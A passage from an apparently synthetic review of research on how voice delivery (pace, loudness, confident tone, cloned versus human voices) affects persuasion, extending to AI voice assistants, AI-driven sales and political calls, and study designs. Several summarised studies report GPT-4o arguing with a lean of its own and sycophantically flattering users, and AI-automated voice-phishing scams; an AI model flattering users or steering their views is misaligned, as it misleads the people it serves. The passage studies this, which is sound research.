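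Later studies disagreed about how speaking speed affects persuasion. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which fast speech helped, hurt or made no difference. Many compared only two speeds, and in some the speakers' pitch or volume may have changed too. In *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, Smith and Shaffer combined different speeds with weak and strong arguments to test whether fast speech gives listeners a direct reason to agree or affects how they process the message.

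Guyer and his co-authors extended this approach in six experiments with 3,958 people. In the two main experiments, they used software to change the pace, but not the pitch, of one woman's recording about a plan for students to work part-time in exchange for lower tuition fees. Some listeners heard strong arguments for the plan, such as smaller classes, and others heard weak ones. People who think carefully should be much more impressed by the strong arguments, so the gap between the two groups' attitudes indicates how carefully they thought about the arguments.

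Across all six experiments, which covered speeds from 113 to 218 words a minute, this gap was largest at moderate speeds (p = .031 for the curve). Listeners also said they were less able to follow speech faster than the woman's normal pace. Very fast speech may therefore make listeners less likely to notice the flaws in a weak offer or the strengths of a good one, which would help explain the conflicting results.

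The evidence for the curve is modest for such a large sample, and the researchers had predicted a straight line for their preregistered experiment. The turning point is also uncertain. In one experiment, the speaker's rated confidence rose from 2.95 out of 7 at 113 words a minute to 5.89 at 192, then fell to 5.39 at 197. Five extra words a minute seem unlikely to have caused that drop.

José Benki and colleagues studied a real decision, whether to take part in a telephone survey, according to Nicholson's report in Scientific American. Callers who spoke at about 3.5 words a second, or 210 a minute, were the most successful at getting people to agree. Varied pitch made no difference, and even callers who paused a lot did better than perfectly fluent ones. But callers who speak at different speeds may also differ in experience and timbre, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pace.

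### Trying to persuade without changing the words

In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) let speakers decide what a persuasive voice was. Each speaker read a positive review twice, once normally and once trying to persuade, with a chance of winning a $50 gift card if the attempt worked. The two readings had the same content apart from a few stray words. Each listener heard one recording.

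| Experiment | Speakers | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 713 | Attitude to a television (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 49 | 1,104 | Attitude to a television (1–7) | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| 3 | 45 | 1,086 | Attitude to a research task (1–7) | 4.51 | 4.86 |
| 4B | 2 | 1,313 | Chose the recommended task | 76% | 81% |

The effects on attitudes were small but consistent, at 0.15 to 0.28 standard deviations. If we picked one listener at random from each group, the one who heard the persuasive reading would have the more favourable opinion roughly 54 to 58 per cent of the time.

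The final experiment measured a choice with a minor but immediate consequence. Participants decided whether to spend the rest of the study guessing emotions from faces, as the speaker recommended, or from body posture. The persuasive reading raised the odds of choosing faces by 40 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 83 per cent), or 0.34 in log-odds. If half the participants would otherwise have chosen faces, this would raise the share to about 58 per cent.

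This estimate is close to those for the synthetic voice in the style of Steve Jobs, but the sample was large enough to exclude zero. However, the choice experiment used only two speakers, selected from 44 because their loudness changed by a typical amount while other features changed little. Van Zant and Berger acknowledge that they may have picked unusually persuasive people. Even if they didn't, two speakers are too few to show how much the effect varies between speakers.

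Listeners' impressions again changed more than their choices. The persuasive reading raised the speaker's perceived confidence by 0.49 standard deviations and likability by 0.56. Its effect on choice was about 0.19 when converted to the same scale.

### Was it the loudness?

When speakers tried to persuade, they spoke louder, varied their loudness more and raised their pitch. Across the first three experiments, only the two loudness measures, and not pitch, pace or pauses, predicted listeners' attitudes.

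Loudness accounts for little of the effect, though. When Van Zant and Berger controlled for both loudness measures, the standardised effect of the persuasive reading on attitudes fell only from 0.10 to 0.09. Listeners were therefore responding mostly to something else in the recordings, perhaps the timing of the emphasis or a change in voice quality.

The result also seems to conflict with Damann and colleagues' finding that average loudness hardly affected willingness to vote for a speaker. But they changed loudness with software, whereas Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their voices. Raising the voice also makes it tenser and brighter, while turning up a recording only makes it louder. If listeners respond to this vocal effort, an assistant won't become more persuasive just by playing its speech louder, and users can turn the volume down anyway.

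### Noticing the attempt

The persuasive readings worked even though listeners noticed the attempt to persuade them. In the third experiment, people who heard a persuasive reading agreed more strongly that the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them (4.56 versus 4.18 out of 7). In the choice experiment, the persuasive reading also made the speakers seem more sincere.

In the first experiment, Van Zant and Berger told half of the listeners that the manufacturer had paid for the review. This lowered opinions of the television but did not significantly change the effect of the voice. They take this as evidence that the effect doesn't depend on going unnoticed. But with 713 people, the margin of error on the difference in voice effect between the two groups was about 0.29 standard deviations, nearly twice the average voice effect. The second experiment, in which some speakers openly said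 that they wanted to convince the listener, was only somewhat more precise. Neither experiment can rule out that knowing the speaker's motive removes much of the voice's influence.

Van Zant and Berger's explanation of the effect leaves it uncertain whether machine voices would produce it. The persuasive reading made listeners think the speaker had enjoyed the task more, and this impression predicted their choices even after accounting for how confident the speaker sounded. Perceived competence and likability did not predict choices. Listeners can reasonably infer enjoyment from the voice of someone who has done the task, but an assistant has never eaten the curry, so its enthusiastic reading is no evidence that it liked the dish. Listeners might still respond as if it were, but experiments with human speakers can't show whether they do.

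### The same sentences from people and their clones

Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025) compared human and AI voices directly in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* Eight Mandarin speakers read ten statements about geography and trivia in both a confident and a doubtful tone. Huawei's voice assistant, Xiaoyi, produced a cloned version of each reading, bringing the total to 320 recordings. Forty native speakers of Chinese rated each recording on 16 seven-point scales.

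The human recordings scored higher than the clones on most scales. The gap was 1.36 standard deviations for humanlikeness, 1.06 for emotional richness and 0.60 for both friendliness and trustworthiness. The clones sounded faster and more nasal.

The researchers then calculated how many points each of the other ratings rose when a recording's confidence rating was one standard deviation higher, and the table shows the results.

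| Rating | Human voices | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Dominance | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Attractiveness | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Friendliness | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Loudness | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Speed | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Confidence had almost the same relationship with trust for human and cloned voices. For the clones, its relationship with friendliness and humanlikeness was more than twice as strong, and its relationship with perceived speed was about half as strong.

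Chen, Pell and Jiang describe these as effects of confident prosody, but their analysis used listeners' confidence ratings, not the tone in which the speaker read each sentence. Someone who likes a recording may rate it highly on everything. Cloning errors could also explain the steeper slopes. If the software garbled some sentences, those clips would sound less confident, less friendly and less human, even if confidence had no effect. Directly comparing the confident and doubtful versions of each sentence would avoid this problem.

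### Does expressiveness fail to make a clone appealing?

The main claim of Chen, Pell and Jiang's paper is that prosody has no effect on the overall appeal of an AI voice. They base it on a principal component analysis, which combines many related ratings into a few scores. One score mostly reflected appeal, including attractiveness and pleasantness. Another, which they call vocal expressiveness, mostly reflected speed and loudness, with smaller contributions from squeakiness, dominance and confidence.

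Appeal rose by 0.45 units with each standard deviation increase in expressiveness for human voices, but did not change significantly for voice clones (a fall of 0.05). The researchers conclude that listeners treat AI voices as an out-group, like speakers with a foreign accent, so AI voices don't gain as much appeal from lively prosody.

But the method partly determines these slopes. Principal component analysis makes the appeal and expressiveness scores uncorrelated across all the recordings. The clones scored lower on appeal and higher on expressiveness, which alone would produce a negative correlation. For the overall correlation to be zero, appeal must rise with expressiveness within at least one of the two sources, so a slope of zero for the clones doesn't have its usual meaning. The method did not guarantee a difference between the slopes, however, so the two sources do seem to differ.

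The recordings themselves could explain this difference without any prejudice against machines. The clones already sounded faster than the people, so clones that sounded even faster may have been too fast to be pleasant. The human voices also had a higher F0 than their clones in the confident readings, but F0 did not differ significantly in the doubtful ones. The cloning software had apparently not reproduced the full contrast between the two tones.

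The analysis also treats 12,749 sets of ratings as independent, although they came from only 40 listeners and eight speakers, so the p-values are too small. The study provides evidence that voices that sound confident also tend to sound trustworthy, whether they are cloned or human. Because listeners made no choices, it provides no evidence that either quality makes people follow a recommendation.

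### Sound, belief and control

Comparisons between human and machine voices often mix up three differences, one of which is acoustic. A clone may be more nasal or have flatter pitch than the original, and listeners can respond to this without wondering where the voice came from. Chen, Pell and Jiang cite an experiment in which people could match two recordings of the same human, or two of the same clone, about 99 per cent of the time. When one recording was human and the other was its clone, accuracy was only about 54 per cent, even with matched prosody, so the cloning had changed something about the speaker's identity.

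The listener's belief about the source also matters. Two people can hear the same recording and react differently because only one thinks it is a machine. Believing that a voice is artificial doesn't always count against it. Chen, Pell and Jiang cite earlier work in which the preference for human voices became weaker when listeners knew which voices were artificial. Perhaps people lower their standards for a machine, or are less disturbed by an odd voice once they can explain it.

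The remaining difference is in what a designer can control, not in how listeners respond. Software can separately vary features that human speakers tend to change together. This was already possible in the early 1970s, when Brown, Strong and Rencher resynthesised two men's voices in *Fifty-four voices from two*. They used every combination of three speeds, three average pitches and three amounts of pitch variation, which gave 27 versions of each voice.

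Current systems make it cheap to do this for every sentence and customer. A restaurant chain could try 27 readings of the curry and keep the one that sells best. It would need to test the winner again on new customers, because with 100 customers per reading and a true order rate of 50 per cent for every reading, the best-selling one would typically appear about ten percentage points better than average by luck alone. Still, a machine that tests many readings could eventually find a more persuasive one than a human would choose by instinct, even if listeners respond to human and machine voices in the same way.

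### Crossing the actual source with the stated source

An experiment can separate the effect of a voice's sound from the effect of listeners' beliefs about who is speaking by varying the two independently. Half the participants hear a human recording and half hear its clone. Within each half, the researchers tell some people that the speaker is a person and others that it is a machine. Within each of these four groups, some hear a lively reading and others a flat one.

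The invented figures below show how many percentage points the lively reading adds to orders for the curry in each case.

| Actual source | Told it is a person | Told it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | +8 | +4 |
| Cloned voice | +6 | +2 |

When the label is the same, the sound of the clone makes the delivery effect two points smaller. When the audio is the same, believing that the voice is a machine makes the effect four points smaller. An ordinary comparison between an openly human speaker and an openly artificial assistant would show a six-point difference without separating the two causes. Better synthesis could remove only the two points due to sound.

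The design works only if the clone reproduces the pitch, pace and pauses of the human recording in both readings. Otherwise the prosody changes with the source, as it did in the confident readings by Xiaoyi. The labels must also be believable. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought they had heard, but should still analyse everyone by the label they received. People who reject the label "person" may be the most careful listeners, and excluding them would make the groups different. Because half the labels are false, researchers must also tell participants the truth at the end.

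Including people who receive no label would show what listeners assume by default. The main obstacle is sample size, because detecting the four-point effect of belief in this example would take nearly 20,000 people if each made one choice. Swapped voices or repeated menus would reduce that number.

### Can listeners tell the difference?

If people can't recognise a synthetic voice, their beliefs about whether a speaker is human will depend on what they are told and what they expect. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested whether people could tell human and AI voices apart in the opening lines of telephone scams. Two voices from the commercial service Play.ht and two American men read the same four scripts, which included fillers such as "uh", in calm and urgent tones. Twenty-two people classified the 16 clips as human or AI, and were right only 37.5 per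 cent of the time.

Listeners scored well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, which suggests that they could hear some difference but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. Most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips human and five of the eight human clips AI. They often based their judgements on pauses, fillers and emotional expression, which the synthetic versions also contained. The two men may simply have sounded stiff when reading a script.

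Bhatti and colleagues also report that d′, a standard measure of how well listeners can tell human and AI voices apart, was close to zero. That is hard to reconcile with 37.5 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI clips, which implies a d′ of about −0.6. Because the study used so few voices and listeners, the result mainly shows that a current commercial voice can pass for human under some conditions. Bhatti and colleagues cite a review of 56 studies that found people's ability to detect deepfakes was inconsistent.

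The Mandarin clones seem to have been easier to recognise. If the humanlikeness ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 1.36 standard deviations would let someone sort the recordings correctly about 75 per cent of the time from a single rating. No single detection rate therefore applies to all synthetic voices, and researchers running an experiment on choice have to measure the rate for the voices they use.

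### Voices that resemble the listener

Cloning can also give an assistant a voice like the user's own. The closest evidence in this literature concerns accents. Chen, Pell and Jiang cite research in which people rated healthcare robots more positively when the robots spoke with a local accent than with a foreign one. Bhatti and colleagues cite work that links similarity in accent and ethnicity to how people respond to telephone scams.

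A voice's similarity to the listener's own depends mainly on its identity, including timbre and accent, rather than on prosody. People do also have characteristic rhythms and intonation. If people trusted a clone of their own voice more than a stranger's, this would be an effect of delivery in the broad sense, but it wouldn't show that pitch or pace caused it. Researchers could vary the prosody of both voices to test whether it influences listeners more when the voice is familiar.

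### What carries over to synthetic speech

Findings that depend on the listener's limits are the most likely to apply to synthetic voices. People can process only so much speech per second, whoever is talking, so very fast synthetic speech should also make it harder to compare good and bad offers. Guyer and his co-authors used software to change the pace in their experiments, much as a TTS system would. The best speed in words per minute will still vary with the language, the clarity of the voice and the difficulty of the message.

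The link between confidence and trust probably holds for machine-generated voices too, since it was about equally strong for the human and cloned voices in Mandarin. The features that make a voice sound confident need checking for each system, because a system may not reproduce them accurately.

Researchers need new experiments with synthetic voices to test effects that depend on listeners' beliefs about the speaker, such as the belief that an enthusiastic speaker enjoyed the product or that a persuasive one is sincere. The five-point shift in Van Zant and Berger's choice experiment is a sensible starting point for planning a study of synthetic speech, but it doesn't predict the result. Older findings that human voices outperformed synthetic ones also need retesting, because those synthetic voices may have been less clear or more monotonous than current ones.

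## Does the voice matter in live calls and conversations with AI?

In a live conversation, people can answer back, interrupt or hang up, which they can't do with a recorded menu. Several research teams have run large experiments in which AI systems talk to people on the phone or through a browser. In one series of commercial calls, tone of voice made a difference. In political conversations, male- and female-sounding voices were equally persuasive on average. Most of the other experiments used a single voice for everyone or changed the words along with the voice, so their results concern content more than delivery.

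### Wording and tone in commercial calls

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 calls from a chatbot to real customers. The experiments varied the form of the sentences, the emotional tone, and the apparent age and gender of the voice. The customers' responses were not hypothetical, unlike those in many of the laboratory experiments.

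One of the comparisons changed the content by having the chatbot make its case as a statement, an ordinary question or a rhetorical question. For a restaurant, these might be "You can have free delivery today", "Would you like free delivery today?" and "Who doesn't like free delivery?" Statements worked best, but questions also differ from statements in intonation.

The comparison of tones is closer to a test of delivery. Gentle and stern voices both did better than a coquettish (playful, flirtatious) one. Few experiments with AI voices have randomly assigned tones to real customers on a similar scale.

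Because the ranking includes no neutral voice, the result doesn't show that a gentle or stern voice wins people over. Coquetry may have put customers off while the other two tones made no difference. A coquettish manner can also involve words. Mandarin speakers, for instance, often produce it with drawn-out particles at the end of a sentence, which a transcript would show. If the scripts were identical, the result came from delivery, but it could still be due to timbre, because a coquettish voice may be thinner or breathier as well as higher.

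The paper's abstract ranks the tones but does not give the size of the differences, and with this many calls even a small difference would be statistically significant. The five experiments average about 24,800 calls each, or about 8,260 per tone if the calls were split evenly among three tones. With two groups of that size, a difference of 0.7 percentage points is significant when 5 per cent of customers say yes, and a difference of about 1.5 points is significant when half do. The advantage of the gentle voice could therefore be much smaller than the shifts of seven to ten points estimated in several laboratory studies.

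The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect. With two groups of 12,400 calls, this result would make a true effect larger than about 1 percentage point unlikely if 5 per cent of customers say yes, or a true effect larger than about 2.5 points unlikely if half do.

### No best voice

The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its tone. For example, a stern tone might help a male voice and hurt a female one, leaving no average difference between the genders. The effects of the voice features also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city, and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. Jia and colleagues conclude that no AI voice is best in every situation and that companies should choose the voice to suit each one.

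This is plausible and agrees with the Mandarin shopping study, in which an urgent voice raised people's intention to buy but lowered their trust. But four features and four kinds of context make 16 possible comparisons, so some of the detailed patterns could be due to chance.

A voice can also change what is said in the rest of a live conversation. A customer who dislikes the tone might hang up before hearing the price, while one who likes it might ask a question that brings out a new selling point. If customers are randomly assigned a voice, researchers can still attribute the difference in outcomes to it, but part of the effect then comes from words that only some customers heard.

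### One prompt, two voices

In *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, Preece describes an experiment at Brigham Young University in which 4,300 people talked on the phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. The researchers gave all the agents the same prompt and randomly assigned them a male- or female-sounding voice. Because men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different, the researchers wanted to separate the effect of the voice from that of the argument. They measured changes in opinion, not choices or actions.

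The voice made no difference to persuasion overall. If half the people heard each voice, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, so a true difference of more than about 0.12 is unlikely. By comparison, the persuasive readings by human speakers in Van Zant and Berger's experiments changed attitudes by 0.15 to 0.28.

*The Sound of Persuasion*, the university's summary of the experiment, reports that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding voices were not. Because the overall difference between the voices was near zero, either this drop in persuasiveness was small or female-sounding voices did slightly better on the other positions. If half of the conversations involved a position against stereotype, the drop would need to be about 0.12 standard deviations to be statistically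 significant, or a little less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier opinions.

Here delivery and content interacted: the same voice helped or hurt depending on what it said. This interaction also seems to depend on what listeners infer about the speaker. A female-sounding voice is no harder to understand when it argues an unexpected position, so listeners were presumably comparing the position with what they expect of women, even though no woman was speaking.

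Preece calls the difference between the voices "gender prosody", which includes pitch, tone and speed. But a male and a female voice also differ in timbre, so the experiment can't show whether prosody was responsible. The agent's exact words could also vary, because the shared prompt fixed only its instructions.

### A month with an engaging voice

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

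The difference between the neutral and the engaging voice was something closer to personality than delivery alone, because the comparison didn't hold the wording fixed. The researchers produced the two voices by giving ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode different instructions about its manner. It is a speech-to-speech system, so an instruction to be engaging can lead to warmer sentences as well as a livelier tone.

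The outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, none of which is a choice between options. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness compared with text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. The evidence that it shrank is weaker because participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and those who talked to it for hours may have been lonelier to begin with.

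The trial's length is still instructive because an experiment with a single menu can't detect whether a pleasant voice makes people come back more often. Someone who uses an assistant every day also gives it many more chances to affect what they buy. To measure these effects, researchers would have to keep the words the same for weeks, which is difficult when people can talk about anything.

### One voice arguing opposite sides

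*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) kept the voice the same and changed the argument, the reverse of the Brigham Young experiment. In the study, 616 people in the United Kingdom rated feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most of them then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly told the model to hold one of these positions, if tenable, or gave it no position. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views instead, in case people change their minds simply by thinking aloud.

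The system was a cascade in which GPT-4o wrote the replies and the same text-to-speech system read them in every conversation. The table shows how far opinions moved compared with the control group, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers mean a move towards "not far enough".

| Model's position | Change in opinion (95% interval) | Conversations with new evidence | Conversations that addressed the user's reasons |
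|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 (−1.27 to −0.65) | 98% | 84.8% |
| None assigned | −0.37 (−0.64 to −0.10) | 73% | 74.4% |
| Too far | +0.38 (+0.14 to +0.62) | 88% | 51.8% |

Switching the side the model argued for therefore moved the average opinion by 1.34 points. The standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be much larger than 5, so this is at least 0.27 standard deviations, and about twice that if opinions had a more typical standard deviation of 2.5 points. In the phone experiment, changing the voice probably had an average effect below 0.12 standard deviations. The topics and listeners were different, but the comparison suggests that what an AI argues matters more than whether it sounds like a man or a woman.

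The model moved people about two and a half times further when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough than when it argued the other side. Frantzi and colleagues think this reflects the model's own leaning, since opinions moved the same way when it had no assigned position. When it argued the other side to people who disagreed, it addressed their reasons in only 24.5 per cent of conversations. The researchers also note that good arguments for that side may be scarcer.

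These are opinions reported immediately after the conversation, not choices. No one had the same conversation in text, so the experiment can't show whether speech made the arguments more or less persuasive.

### The voice that reads the arguments

The delivery may have differed between the two sides even though they used the same text-to-speech system, because the texts differed. The model hedged in 89 per cent of the conversations in which it argued that feminism has gone too far, compared with 56 to 66 per cent in the other two groups. If the system read cautious sentences in a more hesitant voice, the weaker side also sounded less confident. Some of the 1.34 points could then come from delivery, but nobody has measured the delivery in the recordings.

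Frantzi and colleagues distinguish what the model argued from how it managed the conversation, which they call the "pragmatic" dimension and describe as how things are said. But they studied this dimension only through transcripts. They looked for features such as praise, hedging and changes of subject, coding 57 transcripts by hand and using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to code all 452. These features are all part of the content, so a sarcastic "great point" would receive the same code as a sincere one.

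They judged whether each conversation was sycophantic, meaning that the model protected the user's feelings and avoided a real challenge. Sycophancy was not associated with how far people changed their minds, but people felt better after sycophantic conversations, thought the model agreed with them more, and found it more persuasive. This is not evidence about tone, though the pattern resembles the experiments with charismatic robot voices, where listeners' impressions changed more clearly than their behaviour.

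The evidence that sycophancy had no effect on opinions is weak. Since 87 to 98 per cent of conversations in each group were sycophantic, only about 40 that were not sycophantic were left for comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to +0.44 points, which includes an effect as large as the one the model had without an assigned position. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so the model may have flattered certain kinds of people more.

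### Smaller and older tests of spoken persuasion

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also found persuasion through speech, with a newer model. GPT-5 argued for or against claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" over four turns. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and most groups also rated it after every message. In a group of 24 who could talk with the model and hear its replies, beliefs moved further in the intended direction than in a control group that discussed something unrelated (p = .002).

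The audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation, so they could reread anything they had missed. This removes much of the difference between listening and reading. The comparison with text is also unreliable because Moore and colleagues collected some groups at different times, and they advise caution in comparing them. The control group seems to have had only nine people, since the published total is 171, with 24 in the audio group and 138 in the two text groups. The result shows that GPT-5 can persuade people when they hear it, but it doesn't test whether delivery matters, because everyone in the audio group heard the same speech system.

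In the study's group that read arguments on standard topics, people shifted their views less when the messages relied more on a source's authority or credibility (p = .048, 32 people). Moore and colleagues found the same association in an earlier set of 750 debates. The Mandarin shopping study found the opposite for an authoritative voice. Authority may work differently in words than in sound, because readers can judge whether a named expert is credible, but listeners have no claim to check in a firm tone. This is only a hypothesis, because both findings are uncertain.

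In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice changed political opinions more than human speakers did, and reported in the model's system card that it did not. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. The comparison also could not isolate the effect of prosody, because an AI and a person choose different words as well as sounding different.

### Voice and script in simulated scams

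Following a persuasive voice would do the most obvious harm in cases of fraud. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 adults in the United States either a recording or a transcript of a simulated scam call. Some recordings used AI voices and others used human voices. Overall, 16.5 per cent of participants said they would or might comply. Participants were not on a live call and had no money at stake, so this figure measures stated intentions rather than choices.

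The script strongly affected compliance. The same set of AI voices read a donation request and a message about a bank card, and the odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation request. That is a difference of 1.1 in log-odds, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 for the effect of delivery in the better laboratory studies. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of wording, because the two callers asked for different things. Some people who happily give to charity would never discuss their bank card with a stranger.

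The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller. Because listeners rated the call as a whole, we can't tell whether the voice or the script was responsible. Finding the caller persuasive may not even have caused people to comply, since someone who has decided to comply has a reason to describe the caller as persuasive.

A voice could also work against the caller. Several of the 12 people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said that vocal cues in AI calls made them suspicious, and that the same content seemed less artificial as text. Adding a voice therefore doesn't necessarily make a message more persuasive. In the survey, participants also mistook most of the human recordings for AI. Part of the suspicion seems to have come from expecting AI, so better speech synthesis wouldn't necessarily remove it.

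A caller who posed as a relative in distress got the highest rate of compliance, 36 per cent. A familiar voice is part of this deception and may have raised compliance, but so may the story, which was more alarming than the others, and people's sense of obligation to their families. Separating the effect of the voice would require making the same plea in a familiar and an unfamiliar voice.

### Are facts more persuasive than tone?

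Research on text gives some idea of how much content alone can persuade. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 91,000 AI dialogues with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. The most persuasive models filled their replies with claims that a reader could check, and this density of information accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion between models. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting by up to 27 per cent. The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

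This makes it unlikely that an AI needs a special voice to change political opinions. The figure of one half describes differences between chatbots that people read, so delivery could not have explained any of the variation. It doesn't show that facts account for half of persuasion and delivery for at most the other half.

The spoken debates about feminism only partly fit the finding. The most persuasive side offered new evidence in almost every conversation. But the model offered evidence more often when it argued that feminism has gone too far than when it had no position, and it changed opinions about as much both times. The coding recorded only whether evidence appeared, not how much, so it is a poor measure of density.

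Facts may also persuade less when people have to listen to them. The spoken debates averaged about 1,310 words over ten minutes, including what the participants said, and spoken statistics may be as easy to forget as the spoken prices in Park and colleagues' experiments. An assistant that reads out a dense argument may therefore leave listeners with only a general impression of expertise. In that case, a confident delivery would matter more as the number of facts increased. Alternatively, strong facts could be persuasive enough that the voice makes little difference, like the half-price offer in the invented example of the curry. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by recording two versions of an argument, one with few facts and one with many, each in the same two deliveries.

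Political arguments are also a poor model for many everyday requests to an assistant. After ten minutes of arguing about feminism, a person has heard reasons and examples and has had a chance to object. Someone choosing dinner hears a few words about each dish and may not care much which one arrives. Fewer other things influence that choice, so an effect of delivery too small to notice in a political debate could still change the order.

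## How can delivery be separated from content in a conversational AI system?

In a live conversation, unlike when an assistant reads a fixed menu aloud, changing the voice can also change the words. A diner who hears the curry described in a lively voice may ask how spicy it is, and the assistant's answer gives them information that a diner who heard a flat voice and asked nothing doesn't get. If the first diner orders the curry, the reason could be the voice or the extra information.

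### How a voice changes the words

People adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to, which linguists call entrainment. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) reviews research in which people matched an artificial speaker's pitch, loudness, pace and choice of words. The assistant then replies to this altered speech. In a cascaded system, only the user's words can affect the reply. In a speech-to-speech model, the user's tone can affect it too. *TASTE2* notes that a user who sounds distressed needs different words as well as a gentler voice. *ParaS2S* (2025) tests whether models respond to tone in this way. It gives them the same sentence, such as "I just bumped into my ex", in a surprised or a sad tone, and scores both the words and the style of the spoken reply.

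How strongly a user's tone affects the words of the reply depends on the model. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that audio models hold information about how speech sounds but often don't use it. In such systems, the assistant's voice would change the conversation mainly through what users say rather than how they say it.

The delivery can also depend on the user. *Analysis and Utilization of Entrainment on Acoustic and Emotion Features* (Tan, Kargas and colleagues, 2022) describes work with Amazon Alexa on a TTS system that adapts its speech to the user's. Matching acoustic features improved the system, but matching emotion made no obvious difference. Two people assigned to the same "lively" voice may hear different readings if the speech adapts to them, so an experimenter has to switch the adaptation off or treat it as part of the voice.

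### The total effect and the effect with fixed words

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, work out what researchers can learn from an experiment when both sides produce the conversation. They imagine a study in which a chatbot is told to be rude. A therapist calms the conversation down, while an internet troll escalates it. Both people are in the "rude" group, but only the troll has a rude conversation, because of the two people's different characters. Fresh and Shin deal only with text, but the same reasoning applies to voice.

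The total effect of a voice compares people whose assistant uses one voice throughout with people whose assistant uses another, wherever their conversations lead:

P(choice | voice 1) − P(choice | voice 0)

The fixed-words effect is the delivery effect defined earlier, except that the content now includes the whole conversation, h, up to and including the offer:

P(choice | h, d1) − P(choice | h, d0)

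The invented figures below show how the two can differ. Suppose hearing the answer about spiciness makes any diner 20 percentage points more likely to order the curry.

| | Flat voice | Lively voice |
|---|---|---|
| Diners who ask about the curry | 20% | 40% |
| Order rate without the answer | 40% | 45% |
| Order rate with the answer | 60% | 65% |
| Order rate overall | 44% | 53% |

The total effect is nine points. With the words held fixed, the effect is five points, whether or not the diner hears the answer. The other four points arise because 20 more diners in every hundred hear the answer, and hearing it adds 20 points.

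A company deciding which voice to use, or a regulator asking how the voice affects customers, needs the total effect. The fixed-words effect shows whether the sound itself sways people. Either effect can be zero when the other isn't. For example, a dull voice might discourage customers from asking questions and so reduce orders, even if each sentence it speaks would be just as persuasive in any other voice.

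### Why matching transcripts afterwards fails

Fresh and Shin explain why a live experiment gives biased results if it compares only the conversations in which the assistant said the same things. Suppose that neither the voice nor the answer about spiciness affects orders. In each group of 100 diners, 40 are curious about the curry, and 70 per cent of them order it. Of the other 60, 30 per cent order it, so both groups place 46 orders.

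Now suppose half of the curious diners ask about the curry after the flat voice, but all of them ask after the lively one. The conversations in which no one asks have identical words. In the flat group, these conversations come from 20 curious and 60 incurious diners, who place 32 orders, a rate of 40 per cent. In the lively group, they come only from the 60 incurious diners, who place 18 orders, a rate of 30 per cent. The lively voice appears to lower the order rate by ten percentage points, although it had no effect on orders. The two groups were alike at the start, but the voice affected who asked, so the diners left in the comparison differ.

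Almost all longer conversations are unique, so few can be matched with another that has the same words. To measure the effect of delivery with the words held constant, a researcher therefore has to fix the words in advance or randomise the delivery at a chosen moment.

### Re-rendering a single answer

In the simplest design, the researcher asks the assistant a question, saves the text of its answer and has one TTS voice read it in two ways. The rest of the procedure works like an experiment with a fixed menu.

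This measures the fixed-words effect for that answer, but its weakness is that participants hear a reply to somebody else's question. Context also affects how people take a sentence. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" seems sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive replies. A warm reading might help in one of these conversations and irritate the listener in the other.

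A live version avoids much of this problem. The assistant speaks to each participant in a neutral voice until it is about to make an offer. The software then randomly picks how to deliver the offer, and the participant chooses before the assistant speaks again. The words differ from one participant to the next, but not because of the delivery. Randomization also ensures that each delivery follows every kind of conversation, which Fresh and Shin list among the conditions for measuring the effect of a single message. The change of style must be modest, however, or people may respond to the sudden contrast, as they may have in the Mandarin shopping study.

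### Replaying a whole dialogue

A single answer can't show how a delivery affects choices over many turns. A researcher can study this by taking a recorded conversation, keeping the customer's lines, and re-rendering all of the assistant's lines in each delivery. New participants each listen to one version and choose as if they were the customer.

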